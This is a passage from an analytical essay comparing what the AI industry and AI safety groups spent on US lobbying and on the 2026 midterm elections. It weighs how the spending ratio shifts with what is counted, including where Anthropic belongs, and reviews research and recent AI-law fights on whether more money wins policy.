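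Curi's $48 million is also broader than Transformer's pro-safety figure because it includes Guardrails Alliance, which has a nonprofit as well as a super PAC, and donations by individual AI researchers. Curi gives no industry figure on the same basis, so the $48 million can't be compared fairly with Leading the Future's spending. A fair comparison would have to add direct gifts to candidates from people in the industry, but these seem to be small. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists 20 candidates who received direct gifts from people linked to AI companies but no help from a tracked super PAC, and those gifts total about $2 million.

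The two trackers should agree more closely, since both use reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). White's total is $6.7 million higher, probably in part because Transformer undercounted industry spending. By early December, White's tracker listed $37.6 million for Leading the Future alone, almost $10 million more than Transformer showed for the whole pro-innovation side on November 6. Hashim and Irwin had themselves reported $28.4 million for the network three weeks before that. For the South Carolina Senate race, Transformer's tracker listed $3.2 million from the network, while White's lists $5.2 million.

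Late or amended filings could explain this. Transformer's *About This Tracker* says the data refresh every six hours and amended filings automatically replace older ones, so a total can fall as well as rise. Using $37.6 million for the industry side cuts the safety side's lead from 59% to 18%.

Going by White's numbers, it could be smaller still. Subtracting Leading the Future's $37.6 million from the $79 million leaves about $41 million for every other committee in the count, and some of that may have been pro-industry. But Transformer may have missed late spending by the safety side too, and White may not count every committee that Transformer calls pro-safety. Two trackers could easily differ on how to count spending like Public First's $3 million gift in October to another super PAC, one backing the California Democrat Scott Wiener.

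The safety side probably spent more overall, but if White's higher figure for Leading the Future is right, that lead came from its spending on one candidate, Bores, who lost the New York primary. Without the $19 million spent for Bores and the $8.2 million spent against him, the safety side would still lead in Transformer's count, by about $25 million to $20 million. With White's figure, the industry would lead, with about $29 million.

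Committees had to file post-election reports by December 3. Transformer's breakdown of spending by side and White's $79 million figure both predate that deadline, so the margin could still change.

### What happened in November

Most of the AI money was spent before the general election. The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, Sledge found. Gage reports the results for the main committees.

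| Committee | Races that went its way | Races that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (industry) | Jared Moskowitz (D, Florida) won, as did candidates in safe seats | Darline Graham (R, South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (R, Montana) and Laurie Buckhout (R, North Carolina) lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future (industry) | – | Susan Collins (R, Maine Senate), Mike Rogers (R, Michigan Senate) and Ashley Hinson (R, Iowa Senate) lost |
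| Public First (safety) | Manny Rutinel (D, Colorado), Brian Poindexter (D, Ohio), Bob Brooks (D, Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (D, California) and Pete Ricketts (R, Nebraska Senate) won | Carlos De La Cruz (R, Texas), Alex Mealer (R, Texas), Rhett Marques (R, Alabama) and Scott Singer (R, Florida) lost |
| Tomorrow Together (classed as safety) | All six Republicans it opposed lost | – |
| Guardrails Alliance (classed as safety) | All five candidates it opposed lost, four Republicans and a Democrat | – |

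Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan. Wins in such seats are very weak evidence that the spending changed the result. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) illustrates this with the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future lost all three of its competitive general-election races by Gage's count. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, treats only South Carolina as competitive, which would make its record in competitive races a single loss.

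The other side's best record belongs to Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance. Gage says they went "11 for 11", but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so they had ten different targets.

These records are weak evidence about the effect of AI money, because Democrats won almost every named race in the table. They also won both houses of Congress. By the morning after the election, they had flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Franzen (2026) in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, and Gage later put the House gains at more than 40. Kansas elected a Democratic senator for the first time since 1932.

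Public First is the most useful case because it supported candidates of both parties for the same policy reasons. All four of its Democrats in the table won, and four of its five Republicans lost. Its Republicans should have done better if the network's money or message had been decisive. The one who won, Ricketts, also had help from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent almost $13.5 million opposing his independent challenger. In the Florida race, the two AI networks backed opposite sides, and Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. This outcome again fits the national result better than it fits the idea that one network is stronger.

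Husted's defeat is similarly hard to interpret. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to stop his opponent, Sherrod Brown, from returning to the Senate, many times what Tomorrow Together planned to spend on all its races, but Brown still won. This is some evidence that even a very large budget may not overcome a national swing, but it doesn't show that the much smaller sums on Brown's side won him the race.

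The exception to this pattern is Representative Jimmy Gomez, the Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed in California, who lost in a very good year for his party. Guardrails has the best claim to some influence there, though many local factors could have decided the race. Curi reports that some Democrats had objected to the group's strategy of opposing members of their party because it might help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI.

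AI may still have affected how people voted, even if the super PACs didn't. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that more people cited other issues, including the cost of living and government corruption. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people before the general election campaign, AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues. Hashim, who wants strong AI legislation and expects the result to help it, concludes that AI doesn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

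The super PACs' advertising makes their effect harder to isolate. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", while another advertisement called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Voters who responded to messages like these were acting on party loyalty, so their votes don't show which AI policy they preferred.

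A better test would compare Republicans the AI committees opposed with similar Republicans they ignored in similar districts. If the opposed candidates had done clearly worse, the money might have mattered. Win-loss records and spending totals can't provide that comparison.

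## How does the ratio between the two sides change with what is counted?

In 2025 large technology companies spent about $109 million on federal lobbying and safety groups spent perhaps $1.9 million, a ratio of 57 to 1 in industry's favor. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to its AI work that year, and comparing that with the companies' $109 million gives a ratio of 3.2 to 1 in the safety side's favor. Neither comparison is fair. The first compares the companies' lobbying on every subject with safety groups' lobbying on AI alone, and it leaves out grants, which are how safety donors spend most of their money. The second compares grants, many of them for technical research, with lobbying.

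The $1.9 million is only an estimate, because nobody seems to have published a total. It assumes that Americans for Responsible Innovation kept spending $230,000 a quarter, as it did in late 2024, and adds three other groups:

- About $420,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, from Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* (2026). This combines the fund's own $310,000 with an outside firm's $110,000, so it may count some money twice.
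- About $310,000 for the Center for AI Policy, another nonprofit worried about catastrophic risk. Legis1 reports that it spent $77,591 in the first quarter of 2025.
- Just under $200,000 for the Future of Life Institute, which is what The Technoskeptic's projection implies.

Several groups are missing, so the safety side's true figure is probably higher. Using a generous estimate of $9.2 million for ten groups would reduce industry's lead from 57:1 to 12:1.

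### Changing one choice at a time

**AI lobbying instead of all lobbying.** If a fifth of the companies' lobbying concerned AI, as The Technoskeptic assumes, they spent $22 million on it and outspent the safety groups by 11 to 1. If half did, the ratio was 29 to 1. Counting what outside lobbying firms earned from AI-related work raises the ratio instead. Bloomberg Government found that these firms earned almost $92 million from it in the first three quarters of 2025 and almost $130 million over the whole year. The full-year figure is 68 times the safety groups' total. It also exceeds what the big technology companies spent on all their lobbying, because it covers all the lobbying firms' clients.

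Counting only Coefficient Giving's AI policy grants, instead of all its safety grants, turns its 3.2 to 1 lead over the companies' lobbying into a deficit of between 1.6 to 1 and 6 to 1. Policy probably makes up 5% to 20% of its AI commitments in 2026, and applying that share to 2025 gives $18 million to $70 million. If the companies' lobbying is also limited to AI, estimated at a fifth of the total, the result ranges from a narrow industry lead to a safety lead of 3.2 to 1. The policy share is too uncertain to show which side was ahead.

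The ratio depends on whether the count covers one year or several. In 2023, the four largest corporate lobbyists (Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft) spent $58 million, against roughly $46 million in AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a corporate lead of 1.3 to 1. By 2025, the donor led by 5.3 to 1. Adding up 2023 to 2025 gives the donor a lead of 3 to 1, which hides the reversal. Comparing periods of different lengths distorts the ratio more. The Tech Oversight Project's figure of $1.3 billion for lobbying since 2020 is 3.7 times Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2025, but its average over six years is smaller than those commitments.

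The gap between the two sides is narrower when we count money spent instead of money raised. In April 2026, public filings showed $50 million in donations to Leading the Future and its affiliates and a single $50,000 gift to Public First's three super PACs, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The ratio between those figures is 1,000 to 1. The two networks' own fundraising claims, $125 million and nearly $50 million, give 2.5 to 1. Spending by the two sides' committees, as Transformer (2026) counted it that month, gives 2.3 to 1. Citation Needed's figures from around the middle of the year show a smaller difference between the two measures. Leading the Future's super PACs had raised $75.8 million and Public First's had raised $9.2 million, or 8 to 1, but they had spent $24.7 million and $20.8 million, or 1.2 to 1.

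Technology companies spent about $177 million on lobbying the European Union in 2025. Together with the $109 million they spent in Washington, that makes $286 million, or 150 times what safety groups spent on US lobbying. This ratio leaves out safety groups' lobbying in Brussels, for which there is no total. If they had spent as much there as in Washington, the ratio would be 75 to 1. European lobbying also matters for the comparison with grants, because Coefficient Giving funds work abroad as well. Its $351 million in grants is 3.2 times the companies' lobbying in Washington but only 1.2 times their lobbying in both places.

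### Which committees and donors count?

For elections, which side spends more depends on which committees are counted. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026) covers only the two main networks and uses filings up to November 11. It puts Leading the Future's spending at $36.0 million and Public First's at $26.8 million, an industry lead of 1.3 to 1. Transformer's wider count puts spending by all the committees it calls pro-safety, including Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, at $44.4 million. Compared with Leading the Future's $36.0 million, that is a safety lead of 1.2 to 1.

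Transformer's tracker may have shown only $27.9 million for the industry side because its total left out spending against candidates. PaidForPolitics splits Leading the Future's $36.0 million into $27.9 million supporting candidates and $8.2 million opposing one candidate, Alex Bores. The matching $27.9 million figures could be a coincidence, since the tracker's list of individual payments does include spending against Bores. If the tracker's total did leave out such spending, its safety total is also somewhat too low, because some safety committees spent money opposing candidates.

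A broad enough definition of industry would add far more money than any of these figures. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, gave at least $276 million to help Republicans between July and October, according to *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026). It would be a mistake to count this money, because Musk was trying to help one party win Congress and there is little sign that AI rules were the reason. Adding it to Leading the Future's spending would put industry ahead by 7 to 1. The $25 million that Greg and Anna Brockman gave to President Trump's political committee is harder to classify. OpenAI wants a lot from the administration, but the gift was not tied to candidates' positions on AI.

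### Where does Anthropic belong?

Anthropic sells AI, lobbies for stricter rules on it, and has given $40 million to Public First Action. The table shows how the ratio changes when Anthropic is counted as industry, as safety, or as neither. The lobbying columns use only the seven companies whose individual totals for 2025 are known, $77.8 million combined, because the calculation requires a separate figure for Anthropic. The election columns start from $36.0 million for industry and $44.4 million for safety.

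| Anthropic counted as | Lobbying: seven companies | Lobbying: OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic only | Elections: moving only its employees' gifts | Elections: moving all of Public First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 41 to 1, industry | 6 to 1, industry | about even | 3.6 to 1, industry |
| Neither | 39 to 1, industry | 4 to 1, industry | 1.1 to 1, safety | 2 to 1, industry |
| Safety | 15 to 1, industry | 1.6 to 1, industry | 1.2 to 1, safety | 1.2 to 1, safety |

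Including Anthropic adds little to the industry's lobbying total but would add a lot to the safety side's. Anthropic spent $3.1 million on lobbying in 2025, probably more than all the safety groups combined. Its spending has grown since, and in the first half of 2026 it spent 1.6 times as much as OpenAI.

The two election columns differ because it is unclear how much of Public First's spending to attribute to Anthropic. The narrow version moves to the industry side only the roughly $3.2 million that Anthropic's employees gave to Public First's super PACs, while the broad version moves everything those super PACs spent. Citation Needed describes the network as funded chiefly by Anthropic, which would support the broad version. But Public First Action said it had raised over $80 million by the end of June, and Anthropic's second $20 million came in July. If the $80 million figure is right,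 Anthropic supplied at most two fifths of the money. Moving two fifths of the network's spending to the industry side would give industry a lead of 1.4 to 1.

The ratio of money raised depends even more on which side Anthropic is counted on. Leading the Future claimed to have raised $140 million, and Public First Action's total should have reached at least $100 million after the July gift. Industry leads by at most 1.4 to 1 if Anthropic is counted on the safety side, and by up to 3 to 1 if its $40 million is counted on the industry side.

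Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending its gifts on elections, but did not say so publicly until April, when Transformer asked whether the first gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until then, many news outlets had assumed the money would pay for campaigning. Transformer argues that this assumption helped Public First by making it look like a credible rival to Leading the Future, even though none of Anthropic's money went into any race.

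The restriction may still allow advertisements that praise a politician. Public First Action ran one saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him about AI safeguards. That doesn't necessarily count as political activity under tax law, because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote. Under the usual reading of tax law, a 501(c)(4) must keep campaigning below half of its spending. So if Public First Action spends $40 million from Anthropic on public education, it can spend nearly as much of other donors' money on elections.

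Anthropic can be counted as industry because it stands to gain or lose from AI policy. Campaign Legal Center uses this test and puts Anthropic in "Big AI" alongside OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. A company of Anthropic's size can afford testing and security requirements that might put a start-up out of business. The export controls that Anthropic supports would hold back its Chinese competitors. It also sells to the government, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Washington Examiner. Molly White said the fight between the two election networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", as quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). None of this proves that Anthropic wants regulation for commercial reasons, but a test based on financial interest doesn't require that proof.

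The case for counting Anthropic's spending as safety money rests on the policies it supports. In announcing its second gift in July, Anthropic (2026) called for independent evaluation of powerful models, civil penalties, and government power to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. These rules would bind Anthropic itself, while Leading the Future campaigns for much lighter regulation. Adding Anthropic's spending to Leading the Future's would therefore give the wrong total for money that supports strict rules. But not all of Anthropic's lobbying belongs on the safety side, since some of it concerned government procurement and the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

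Leaving Anthropic out makes sense when comparing philanthropists with the companies that want lighter rules. But it excludes $40 million, about what safety groups would spend on lobbying in 20 years at their 2025 rate.

Financial interest seems the better test for a charge of capture, because companies can benefit from regulation as well as from its absence. Anthropic is part of the industry by that test. People often quote the industry total as money spent against regulation, but a total that includes Anthropic can't be used that way.

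### Employees who disagree with their employers

Donations from AI company employees raise a similar question on a smaller scale. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of Leading the Future's biggest donors, while OpenAI researchers, including one Curi names as Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, have given to candidates who favour regulation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* reports that a $250,000 gift to Public First apparently came from a Google employee.

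Direct donations to candidates are easier to add up. By the end of March 2026, OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000 and Anthropic employees more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Many of the largest donors at OpenAI seemed to work on safety. But the employer listed in a filing can be out of date. One person whose $17,500 in donations was listed under OpenAI had left for Anthropic in 2024.

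The safety side leads in overall election spending by 1.2 to 1, and that ratio stays the same whichever side OpenAI employees' $300,000 is added to. Adding Anthropic employees' direct gifts barely changes it. These donations may matter more than their size suggests, because candidates decide how to spend them.

Applying one rule to every donor is still worthwhile. Brockman and Cerón Uribe are both industry donors if classified by employer, but they are on opposite sides if classified by the policies they support. Classifying by policy seems more sensible for personal gifts, since the company neither chose the recipient nor paid, although employees who own shares also have a financial interest.

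### The closest comparisons

The table gives the most comparable figures for each channel. The safety side excludes Anthropic's own lobbying and donations in the lobbying rows but includes them in the row on money raised.

| Channel | Industry | Safety | Ratio | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying on all subjects, 2025 | $109 million | $1.9–9.2 million | 12 to 57 to 1, industry | High on who leads, low on the size |
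| Federal lobbying on AI, 2025 | about $22 million, if a fifth concerns AI | $1.9–9.2 million | 2 to 11 to 1, industry | Low |
| EU lobbying, 2025 | $177 million | no total | none | – |
| Federal elections, 2026: two main networks | $36.0 million | $26.8 million | 1.3 to 1, industry | Fairly high |
| Federal elections, 2026: main industry network and all pro-safety committees | $36.0 million | $44.4 million | 1.2 to 1, safety | Moderate |
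| Election networks, money raised by mid-2026 | $140 million | at least $100 million | up to 1.4 to 1, industry | Low, as the networks supplied the figures |
| Policy grants, 2026 | no total | $50–200 million | none | – |

The Technoskeptic's claim that industry outspends safety groups by 200 to one does not hold for AI lobbying in 2025. It relies on a much broader total from 2023. A ratio in the hundreds is possible for 2023 if all the companies' lobbying is included, because the safety groups had barely begun to lobby. The Center for AI Policy, for example, filed its first disclosure that December.

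Hamza Chaudhry's estimate of "five to one, ten to one" looks more accurate. If a fifth of the 2024 lobbying spending by nine technology companies concerned AI, and safety groups spent about as much that year as in 2025, the ratio was 9 to 1. The match is partly luck, because Chaudhry was comparing companies with all of civil society, not just safety groups.

When all lobbying is counted, industry spent tens of times as much as safety groups in 2024 and 2025, and the same is probably true for 2026. Eleven companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). That is 42 times what the safety groups would have spent in that quarter at their 2025 pace.

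The industry's committees outspent the safety side's on elections until the spring of 2026, but by late June the safety side's had spent more. The safety side was outspent across the whole campaign only if the count leaves out Public First's allies or treats Public First as industry.

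## Does the side that spends more get the policy it wants?

Spending ratios matter to a charge of capture only if money brings influence. Political scientists have looked for that link for decades and found little sign of it in Congress, but somewhat more in the federal agencies that write detailed rules. Almost nobody has measured it for AI policy.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues studied who wins in Washington. They drew organisations at random from lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance, and asked a lobbyist at each which federal issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payment rates for social workers in nursing facilities. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue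 for about four years. Random selection matters because the cases that make the news tend to be scandals and famous victories, which make lobbying look more powerful than it usually is.

They then sorted everyone active on an issue into sides by the outcome each wanted. The side with the larger lobbying budget got its way on 52% of the 64 issues where they could compare the sides. The side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47%. None of the eight measures of resources they tried, including members and friends in government, predicted the winner significantly better than chance. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

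The side that spends more does not always get the policy it wants, partly because a well-funded campaign tends to provoke a well-funded response, and partly because rich and poor groups often end up on the same side. Telephone companies that wanted to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills, for instance, recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups. They had nearly 100 groups behind them and no organised opposition, and only two members of the House voted against their bill. The bill still failed, because the Senate ran out of time and the budget surplus that would have paid for it then disappeared.

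Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues, most of them more evenly matched than AI lobbying, where companies outspend safety groups by at least twelve to one if all the companies' lobbying is counted. Only 19 of the issues had a large imbalance of resources. On 12 of those, the richer side wanted to change policy, and policy changed on five (42%), about the same as the rate for all issues within four years (41%). On the other seven, the richer side was defending existing policy, and it won six times. Money may therefore do more to block changes than to bring them about, but seven cases is a very small sample.

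A statistical model of all the contested issues points the same way. It also shows how much the president matters.

| Side | What changes | Chance of success after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Defending existing policy | Its resource advantage rises from the 20th to the 80th percentile | From 76% to 94% |
| Seeking change | Its resource advantage rises from the 20th to the 80th percentile | From 17% to 32% |
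| Defending existing policy | The administration starts pushing for change | From 88% to 29% |
| Seeking change | The administration starts defending existing policy | From 24% to 6% |

The effect of resources was weaker after four years, and for the side seeking change it disappeared.

Citizen groups did better than expected given their budgets. On average, they spent about a sixth as much on lobbying as business corporations did, yet coalitions that included them won seven of 16 fights with business. Unions lost nine of their 11 fights with business.

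These results probably understate the effect of money. The study had to use organisations' overall budgets, and a company with a huge budget may have spent almost none of it on the issue being studied. The fights also took place before 2010, when court rulings cleared the way for super PACs. And existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, as Baumgartner and colleagues point out. A company that successfully defends it may therefore be keeping something it paid for years ago.

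Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that spending cancels out overall while a few entrenched groups still get much of what they want. Meta and Google could be such groups. But the 98 issues don't support this suggestion, because sides that included organisations from Fortune magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies did no better than other sides.

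### What money does buy

Money may buy something short of a policy, such as a meeting. Donation records can't easily show this, because donors mostly give to politicians who agree with them and might have met them anyway. Kalla and Broockman tested it with an experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 House offices, all of one party, to meet about a dozen of its local members, all of them campaign donors, to discuss a bill banning a chemical. A third of the offices, chosen at random, received an email that described the members as donors, and the rest received one that described them as constituents.

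About half of the offices in each group agreed to some kind of meeting. But 12.5% of those that knew about the donations (8 of 64) offered a meeting with the representative or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of the others (3 of 127). Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, although with so few offices the true ratio could be well above or below five to one. The experiment provides little evidence about policy, because only nine representatives signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and the House never voted on it.

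The emails didn't say that the members had donated to the representative they wanted to meet. If this result holds for AI, people connected with either super PAC network and AI company employees who donate could find it easier to meet senior officials they have never supported, which would leave those officials less time for everyone else.

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, noticed that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which fits badly with the common assumption that lobbyists use meetings to change legislators' minds or trade support for votes. The contributions also seem too small to buy anything. One careful study that Hall and Deardorff cite found that farm groups' extra contributions around favourable votes came to about $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990.

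Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators care about many issues but have too little time and staff to work on all of them. In their theory, lobbyists subsidise allies with free research, political intelligence and labour, and the allies then do more of what they already wanted to do. This would explain why think tanks with no money for campaigns still get plenty of access. Hall and Deardorff do not test the theory, but Serlin and You (2026) also find that much of the evidence conflicts with the idea of lobbying as a trade of favours, and they use the subsidy theory as an alternative in their work on trade policy.

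The theory applies to both sides of the AI debate. A Google lobbyist who drafts an amendment for a friendly senator provides a subsidy, and so does a foundation that pays for a fellow in the senator's office, and neither needs to change anyone's mind. A subsidy probably helps most when a legislator is willing but nobody in the office understands the subject, which was true of AI in much of Congress in 2023. It can also shift an office's effort toward the subject that comes with free help. Suresh Venkatasubramanian had a similar worry that catastrophic risk would crowd out other harms, though free help could also give an office's own staff more time for those harms.

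### Business and the agencies

Business has a clearer advantage in federal agencies. When an agency proposes a rule, anyone may send written comments, which the agency must consider before it decides. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from business influenced the final rules, and that influence grew as business's share of the comments rose.

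Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules and found something similar at a later stage, when the White House budget office reviews rules before they take effect. A rule was more likely to change during the review if only business groups had lobbied the office about it, but not if only public interest groups had. Some of this could be because business lobbies hardest on rules that the White House already dislikes.

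Agencies also mention many comments they don't follow. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) cites research by Alexander Love on 854 rules from 2017 to 2023. About two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies discuss comments partly to protect themselves in court, so a company can get a long, respectful answer without getting the change it wanted.

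A company may also influence policy through nonprofits it funds. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) found that when companies give to nonprofits, the nonprofits' comments on proposed rules resemble the donor's. Companies may choose nonprofits that already agree with them, so the resemblance doesn't show that anyone changed position for money. But a regulator who doesn't know about the gift will think that two independent organisations have reached the same conclusion. Safety donors and their grantees could create the same impression, though the study covers only corporate gifts.

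### Does early money go further?

One lesson this research suggests for AI is that a very large budget often achieves little beyond matching the other side or keeping things as they are. In a state capital, AI companies can usually win by stopping a bill, which keeps things as they are. But in Washington many of them want Congress to override state laws, which requires a new federal law and is much harder.

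Modest sums may also go further if a group spends them early, on expertise and on getting an issue noticed. Baumgartner and colleagues draw on earlier work by one of them, Jeffrey Berry, about liberal citizen groups that influenced Congress. These groups worked on the same issues for years and employed specialists whom staffers and reporters learned to call. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), policy historians also tend to credit major changes to advocacy groups more often than to business groups, which are far more numerous.

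The second lesson has less evidence. None of these studies measures influence per dollar. Historians may notice a public campaign and miss a trade association that kept a bill from reaching a vote. The citizen groups that lasted for decades are also the successful ones, and many others presumably spent their money on experts whom nobody consulted. The lesson is still a good reason not to assume that a group with a hundredth of the money has a hundredth of the influence.

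Companies can invest early too. In Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews with specialists, agenda-setting came up more than any other channel of industry influence. Advocacy, which includes lobbying, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in ten, information management in nine, and media capture in seven. These counts show which channels the specialists noticed and don't measure how well they worked. But if the specialists are right, much of the industry's influence comes through channels that lobbying totals leave out.

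### What companies tell AI regulators

Tran and colleagues looked at one of these channels directly. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They removed short comments and mass mailings, then used language models to extract and classify the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

Comments from companies had fewer citations than those from any other kind of organisation, which suggests that companies were not overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as comments from companies, and universities cited research about eight times as often. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of companies, which may mean that companies leave the formal arguments to their associations. Tran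 and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of information capture through public comments alone.

That conclusion seems right for the number of citations, but the method could miss other forms of information capture. Comparing comments of equal length removes any advantage a company gets from writing more. A company can also know things about its own systems that no published source contains. Citing many sources doesn't make a group neutral either, because an advocate can easily find 50 that support their position. Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" who widen the choices before regulators, but they didn't record which policies the comments supported.

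Just 38 organisations made 55% of all the citations to a commenter's own work. Thirteen were civil society groups and ten were companies, so companies aren't the only ones that cite themselves. The study can't show whether these citations changed any rules, partly because many of the proposals and requests haven't led to a rule.

*Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper by Dinesh from Georgetown University, compares companies' requests with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Several requests match the plan closely. Amazon and Google wanted the federal government to override state AI laws, and the plan proposed directing federal money away from states with burdensome ones. Meta asked for support for open models and for a national permit for data centres, and the plan included both. But Google, OpenAI and Meta wanted looser export controls, and the plan called for stricter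 enforcement.

Dinesh argues that the similarities can't be a coincidence because agencies must consider the comments they receive. But that duty applies to binding rules, and the plan wasn't one. The administration already favoured deregulation and would probably have wanted many of the same policies anyway. The permit is better evidence of influence because it is so specific. It looks like the kind of help Hall and Deardorff describe, in which a company works out the details for officials who already share its aim.

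The paper also has data relevant to the guess that a fifth of technology companies' lobbying concerns AI. Eight companies reported lobbying on a combined 401 bills and resolutions in 2024, of which 84 (21%) had AI, algorithms or deepfakes in the title. The count may include the same bill more than once and doesn't show how much money went to each, so its agreement with the guess could be a coincidence.

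### Three fights over AI laws

In three prominent fights over AI laws, the side with more money won one, lost one, and has so far got only part of what it wanted in the third. These cases can't prove that spending does or doesn't affect policy. Nobody knows what would have happened if that side had spent less, and companies probably spend most when they expect trouble, which makes their spending look less effective than it is. Prominent fights are also a poor sample, because the most successful lobbying may stop a bill before the public hears of it.

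**California's SB 1047** would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was one of its sponsors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

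California's lobbying reports, like the federal ones, don't divide spending by bill, so there is no reliable total for either side. The opponents had far more money available, and they won. But they were also defending existing policy, where money seems to help most, and they had to persuade only Governor Newsom. His veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security. Those may have been his real reasons. Several prominent California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill.

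The companies' victory was also incomplete. A year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It is weaker than SB 1047 would have been, but stricter than the outcome the companies won in 2024.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies, Andreessen Horowitz and officials in the Trump administration supported the provision. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

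The moratorium was defeated overwhelmingly, although the technology companies had far more money than the safety groups that opposed it. State attorneys general, Republican governors, children's advocates and the music industry also opposed it. Their political influence doesn't appear in any lobbying total, and nobody can say how much the safety groups added. This time the companies were the ones seeking change, so the result fits the general pattern in which existing policy survives. It was unusual mainly because the administration was on the losing side.

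The margin makes the moratorium look less popular than it was. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for it, voted to remove it after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Many other supporters probably did the same once they saw it would fail.

Supporters of federal preemption of state AI laws tried again in late 2025 but failed to get it into the annual defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order gave the industry part of what it wanted but couldn't repeal any state law by itself.

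Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, was an encouraging example. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Fairshake spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. But Trump also supported cryptocurrency, so the law is weak evidence that the money alone was effective.

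By July 2026, Republicans in Congress had tried and failed several times to override state AI laws, CNBC reported. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise still said that preemption would be "the foundation of anything we do". The two election networks' positions were closer than their advertising implied. Brad Carson of Public First Action, which had fought preemption, accepted it as a natural part of a comprehensive federal law. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future denied that his group opposed state laws and pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act.

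The RAISE Act shows how hard it can be to say who won. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future supported the final version but still campaigned against Alex Bores, who had pushed for the stronger one. A simple count of wins and losses would record the act as a win for safety groups because it became law, even though the industry got a milder version than the legislature had passed.

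Congress had still not passed a preemption law by early December 2026. Transformer reported that month, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that none of the three major proposals to regulate frontier AI would override stronger state laws. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which probably rules out preemption without federal rules to replace the state ones. Those rules would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

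## Which side's money is examined more closely?
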